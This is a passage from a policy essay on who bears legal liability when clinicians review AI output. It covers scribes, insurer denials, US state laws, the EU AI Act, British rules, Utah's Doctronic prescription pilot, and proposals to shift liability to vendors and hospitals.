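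Newer medical experiments support the concern but suggest that urgency is only part of the problem. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had 75 minutes for six cases, and errors planted in ChatGPT's output still lowered their scores. The fourth condition is also weaker than it sounds, because it depends on what the software is intended to let a clinician do. A maker can supply a clear explanation without showing that it helps clinicians catch more errors, and in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment explanations did not reliably help. Some software therefore avoids the regulator's review because a clinician is supposed to check its output, though nobody has to test whether that check works.

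State laws deal more directly with insurers. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny care as medically unnecessary. Arizona passed a similar law in 2025 that requires a medical director to review each of these denials and exercise independent judgement. Medicare's WISeR pilot also requires a clinician to review denials. California's law sets no minimum time for the review, so a patient who suspects that a doctor signed her denial in a second or two would need the insurer's logs to prove it.

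When a clinic uses generative AI to write to a patient about her clinical information, California's AB 3030 requires the message to disclose this and explain how to reach a person. The clinic can leave out the notice if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. This exemption is reasonable if the provider reads carefully, but in Biro and colleagues' simulation, physicians let through about two thirds of the faulty drafts. A patient who received one of those replies would have no right under AB 3030 to the notice that might have made her question it.

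Other states require disclosure even when a doctor is involved. In Texas, a doctor who uses AI for diagnosis must tell the patient and review the AI's output. McDermott's *How the Utah AI Policy Act Impacts Health Professionals* describes Utah's original rule, which required physicians to disclose their use of generative AI prominently and in advance but did not require the patient's consent. Utah has since amended that law.

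### European and British rules

The European Union's AI Act divides oversight duties between the maker and the hospital. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that a supervisor can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, a hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, lists the maximum fine for breaching the duties on high-risk systems as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

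The guide was written for a deadline of August 2026, but an amendment in force since July has postponed these duties. They will now apply from December 2027 to certain listed uses, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and from August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety certification, such as many medical devices. Hospitals may need the extra time. In a survey the guide cites, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready.

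The guide places appointment scheduling in the lowest risk category, which carries no specific legal requirements. Like the American distinction between administrative and clinical software, this classification is a weak indicator of potential harm, since a scheduling agent can fail to report a chemotherapy patient's fever.

Britain has no general AI statute and relies on existing medical and professional rules. NHS England makes staff responsible for checking an AI scribe's output, and it warned in its 2025 guidance that health service organisations could still be liable for claims arising from the use of scribes. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, holds them responsible for the decisions they make with AI. Neither position settles how a court would divide the cost between a doctor, her employer and the software's maker.

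### One injury and four possible defendants

Suppose an American woman with back pain tells her doctor that her left foot has become weak. The doctor orders an urgent scan, but the AI scribe omits the weakness from the note, and the doctor signs it. The insurer's software finds only ordinary back pain in the record, and a reviewer refuses to cover the scan. By the time the doctor gets the refusal reversed, the weakness is permanent.

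| Defendant | What the patient could argue | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | She signed a note that left out something she had heard | Proving that the omission, rather than the refusal, caused the injury |
| Hospital | It answers for its employee, or gave her too little time to review notes | The doctor may not be an employee |
| Scribe's maker | The product was defective, or the maker gave inadequate warnings | Proving the defect, when the doctor was supposed to catch the omission |
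| Insurer | Its reviewer refused necessary care | Federal law may block the claim or limit it to the price of the scan |

The claim against the doctor would be for malpractice. The patient would have to show that a reasonably careful doctor would have acted differently and that this would have prevented the injury. Blaming the software for an omission would be a poor defence for a doctor who was in the room.

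The standard of reasonable care may also change as AI improves. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "professional exigibility" for the question of when a validated tool is established and accessible enough that a doctor can reasonably be expected to consider it. After that point, a doctor could face a claim for ignoring the software as well as for trusting it.

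Jurors' attitudes may already push doctors toward agreeing with AI advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment in which about 2,000 American adults judged hypothetical cases. Doctors who accepted AI advice to give standard care faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. Rejecting AI advice to give unusual care did not protect doctors in the same way.

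A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence. It can also be negligent itself, as the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* in 1965. The patient could argue that the hospital bought a scribe without testing it, or scheduled so many visits that nobody could read the notes. This claim fits the evidence on workload well, but she would need the hospital's own records to support it.

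The maker may argue that it warned the doctor to check every draft. American courts have long accepted a version of this argument for drugs and devices. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a maker can meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor rather than the patient, but the doctrine doesn't excuse a defective design. *Lowe v. Cerner* alleged that a confusing order screen had turned a doctor's request for continuous oxygen monitoring after surgery into one for periodic checks, and the patient suffered brain damage. A trial judge ruled for the software company, but a federal appeals court revived the claim in 2022.

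FDA review can protect a device's maker from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over devices that have passed the agency's most demanding review. Most AI devices reach the market through less demanding routes, which usually don't give that protection, and an AI scribe may not have gone through FDA review.

The claim against the insurer depends heavily on the patient's plan. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), the Supreme Court ruled that members of employer plans could not use state law to sue for injuries caused by a refusal of coverage. Federal law lets them recover the benefit itself, so this patient might get the price of the scan but nothing for the injury to her foot. The ruling against Cerner and those in the lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Cigna decided only which claims could go ahead. None established how carefully a clinician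 must check AI output.

### Liability under the Utah agreement

Utah's agreement with Doctronic on prescription renewals, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, limits professional discipline but preserves patients' right to sue. The state's licensing division will not penalise Doctronic for unlicensed practice while the company follows the pilot's rules. The division also will not enforce a list of conduct rules against a doctor who is only the named prescriber for a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient.

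The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy publicly describes the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians as "untouched". The standards still exist, but the authority that enforces them has agreed not to act when a doctor merely lends her name, which is hard to reconcile with that description.

Doctronic's *Terms of Service* treats each renewal as the practice of medicine by the named physician, whether or not she reviews it, so she could still face a lawsuit. In the pilot's third phase, the named physicians would be responsible for many decisions that no doctor had seen. A harmed patient could argue that a careful doctor would have asked for a kidney test before the renewal. The physician might reply that she had followed a state-approved protocol, but it is unclear how a court would weigh that.

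Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports Michelle Mello's criticism that Doctronic disclaimed liability for harm caused by its products. Doctronic's current terms no longer apply the AI disclaimers to Utah prescription renewals. They limit the company's liability for renewals to the amount of its insurance. For the free chatbot, the limit is $200 or what the user paid in the past six months, whichever is greater.

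Most disputes must go to individual arbitration unless the patient opts out within 30 days of registering or agreeing to the terms. Arbitration is usually private, so other patients and doctors might learn little from a successful claim.

Before launch, Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Utah's AI office says its agreements require companies to carry such insurance or insure themselves. The agreement that Doctronic signed in October 2025 has no insurance clause, so the state may have added this requirement later.

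The doctor who originally prescribed the drug is also in a difficult position. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that members of the state medical board worried about liability. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told them that individual physicians could not opt out because the choice belonged to the patient. The software might therefore renew a drug that the doctor had planned to stop at the next visit. The board could object but not intervene, because its role is advisory, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

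Federal regulators have left oversight of the pilot to Utah for now. The FDA's guidance treats software as a device if it gives recommendations to patients rather than professionals, yet the agency told Politico that the pilot fell outside its purview. Lowell Schiller, the FDA's former chief counsel, thought the agency might keep deferring to the state or later require the technology to comply with federal rules. A company could therefore meet every term of its state agreement and still face federal action.

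### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the wider problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the system rather than the person, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. The pilots received much of the blame, although automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

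Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *Clinician in the loop* (*The BMJ*, 2026) that medicine is repeating this pattern by shifting responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. They describe a specialist who judges a patient's thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the warning, the patient may undergo an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she could be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the software was right.

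In *Who's really in the loop?*, published in *The Lancet*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue that AI can spread existing inequities at great scale, that a single reviewer may not see harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups, and that clinicians lack the time and authority to question the output. A doctor who sees one wrongly downgraded patient, for example, cannot know that the software downgrades similar patients across the country. They add that constant human oversight is unrealistic in poorer countries where each clinician has very many patients.

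The claim that review shifts blame to clinicians is better supported than the claim that it adds no safety. NHS England's rule and Doctronic's terms both make a clinician responsible for output she did not write. RaDonda Vaught was prosecuted while the state health department did not discipline her hospital, which shows how heavily blame can fall on the last person in a chain. But there are too few rulings on medical AI to show how often clinicians are held liable.

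The evidence that review improves safety varies by task. Review removed most of the significant errors from notes made by speech recognition but missed most of the faulty replies to patients. A clinician's signature can reflect a useful check, but it doesn't prove safety, so a single legal rule for every kind of review is hard to justify.

### What a named clinician adds

Defenders of human review can point out that a patient needs someone to hold to account. A doctor can lose her licence, owes the patient a duty and usually has insurance. The patient can question her, complain about her or sue her without first finding out which company trained the model. This matters most when the maker is abroad or has gone out of business.

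A clinician can also refuse to apply an insurer's criteria when they do not fit a patient, while software that follows those criteria will reject an unusual request every time. She may have information the software lacks. For example, a man's blood pressure tablets may look suitable on paper, but his doctor may remember that he fell twice last month. Tambone and colleagues consider judging what general evidence means for one person's circumstances a part of medical responsibility that better technology does not replace.

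These arguments work best for a treating doctor with enough time. An insurer's reviewer sees only the file and so has little context to add. Utah's named prescriber cannot refuse a renewal she does not see. Nurses may have the right to refuse but hesitate to use it, as the Black Book survey suggested. Tambone and colleagues accept the point and argue that the person overseeing the machine must be competent and independent as well as present.

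Compensating injured patients is also a weak reason to hold the clinician responsible, because an insured company can pay them too. The case for holding a clinician responsible is stronger when personal risk makes her check more carefully and she has a realistic chance of finding the error.

### Moving liability to makers and hospitals

The strongest argument for making vendors pay is that they see far more cases than any doctor. Suppose an AI scribe makes an error that disables a patient in one of every 100,000 notes. A doctor who signs 4,000 notes a year would see such an error about once in 25 years, too rarely to learn much from it. A vendor whose software writes 10 million notes a year would cause about 100 of these injuries annually. If each injury costs $1 million, a vendor liable for all of them has a financial reason to spend up to $100 million a year on prevention, and most of that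 reason disappears if doctors pay instead.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will not have to prove that the maker was negligent. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

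Vendor liability has drawbacks. To avoid lawsuits, a company may add a warning to every uncertain sentence, which would worsen alert fatigue. The vendor also cannot control whether a clinic switches off a safety feature or gives doctors ten seconds to review each note. A fair rule would have to separate harm caused by the product from harm caused by how the clinic used it.

Licensing would treat an AI system more like a junior doctor. A regulator could test it, restrict it to certain tasks, supervise its early work and suspend it after serious errors. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. Utah's phases already resemble supervised probation, although the state insists that its agreements are not licences.

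Software differs from a doctor in ways that complicate licensing. A doctor stays much the same from one day to the next, but a vendor can replace a model overnight, so a licence would have to cover a particular version and require new tests after major changes. Suspension is also harder, because colleagues can take over one doctor's patients, while suspending a widely used renewal agent could leave thousands of people without prescriptions on the same day. Software also cannot pay damages, so an insured company would still have to be liable for the harm it causes.

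Abulibdeh and colleagues want to shift liability to the organisations that design and deploy AI. They also propose giving communities the power to suspend harmful systems and treating AI as one voice in a clinical discussion. Holding hospitals liable has a practical advantage because they choose the software, set the schedule and hold the logs. If a review fails because the doctor had too little time, the hospital can fix the problem, but the doctor working through the queue often can't.

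The duty would have to cover how review works in practice. A hospital could satisfy a vague requirement with a training video and a policy that meets van de Sande and colleagues' four conditions on paper. A court or regulator could ask for more useful evidence, such as how long reviewers spent on each case and how many planted errors they caught.

However, that could discourage honest testing. If a hospital finds that its doctors miss half of the planted errors, an injured patient's lawyer could use the result as evidence against it. American law already keeps some safety data confidential when hospitals share it with registered patient safety organisations. Similar protection for review tests would encourage hospitals to run them, but it could also hide from an injured patient that the hospital knew its safeguard was failing. Lawmakers could reduce that conflict by protecting the test results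 while requiring hospitals to disclose whether they tested and what they changed afterwards.
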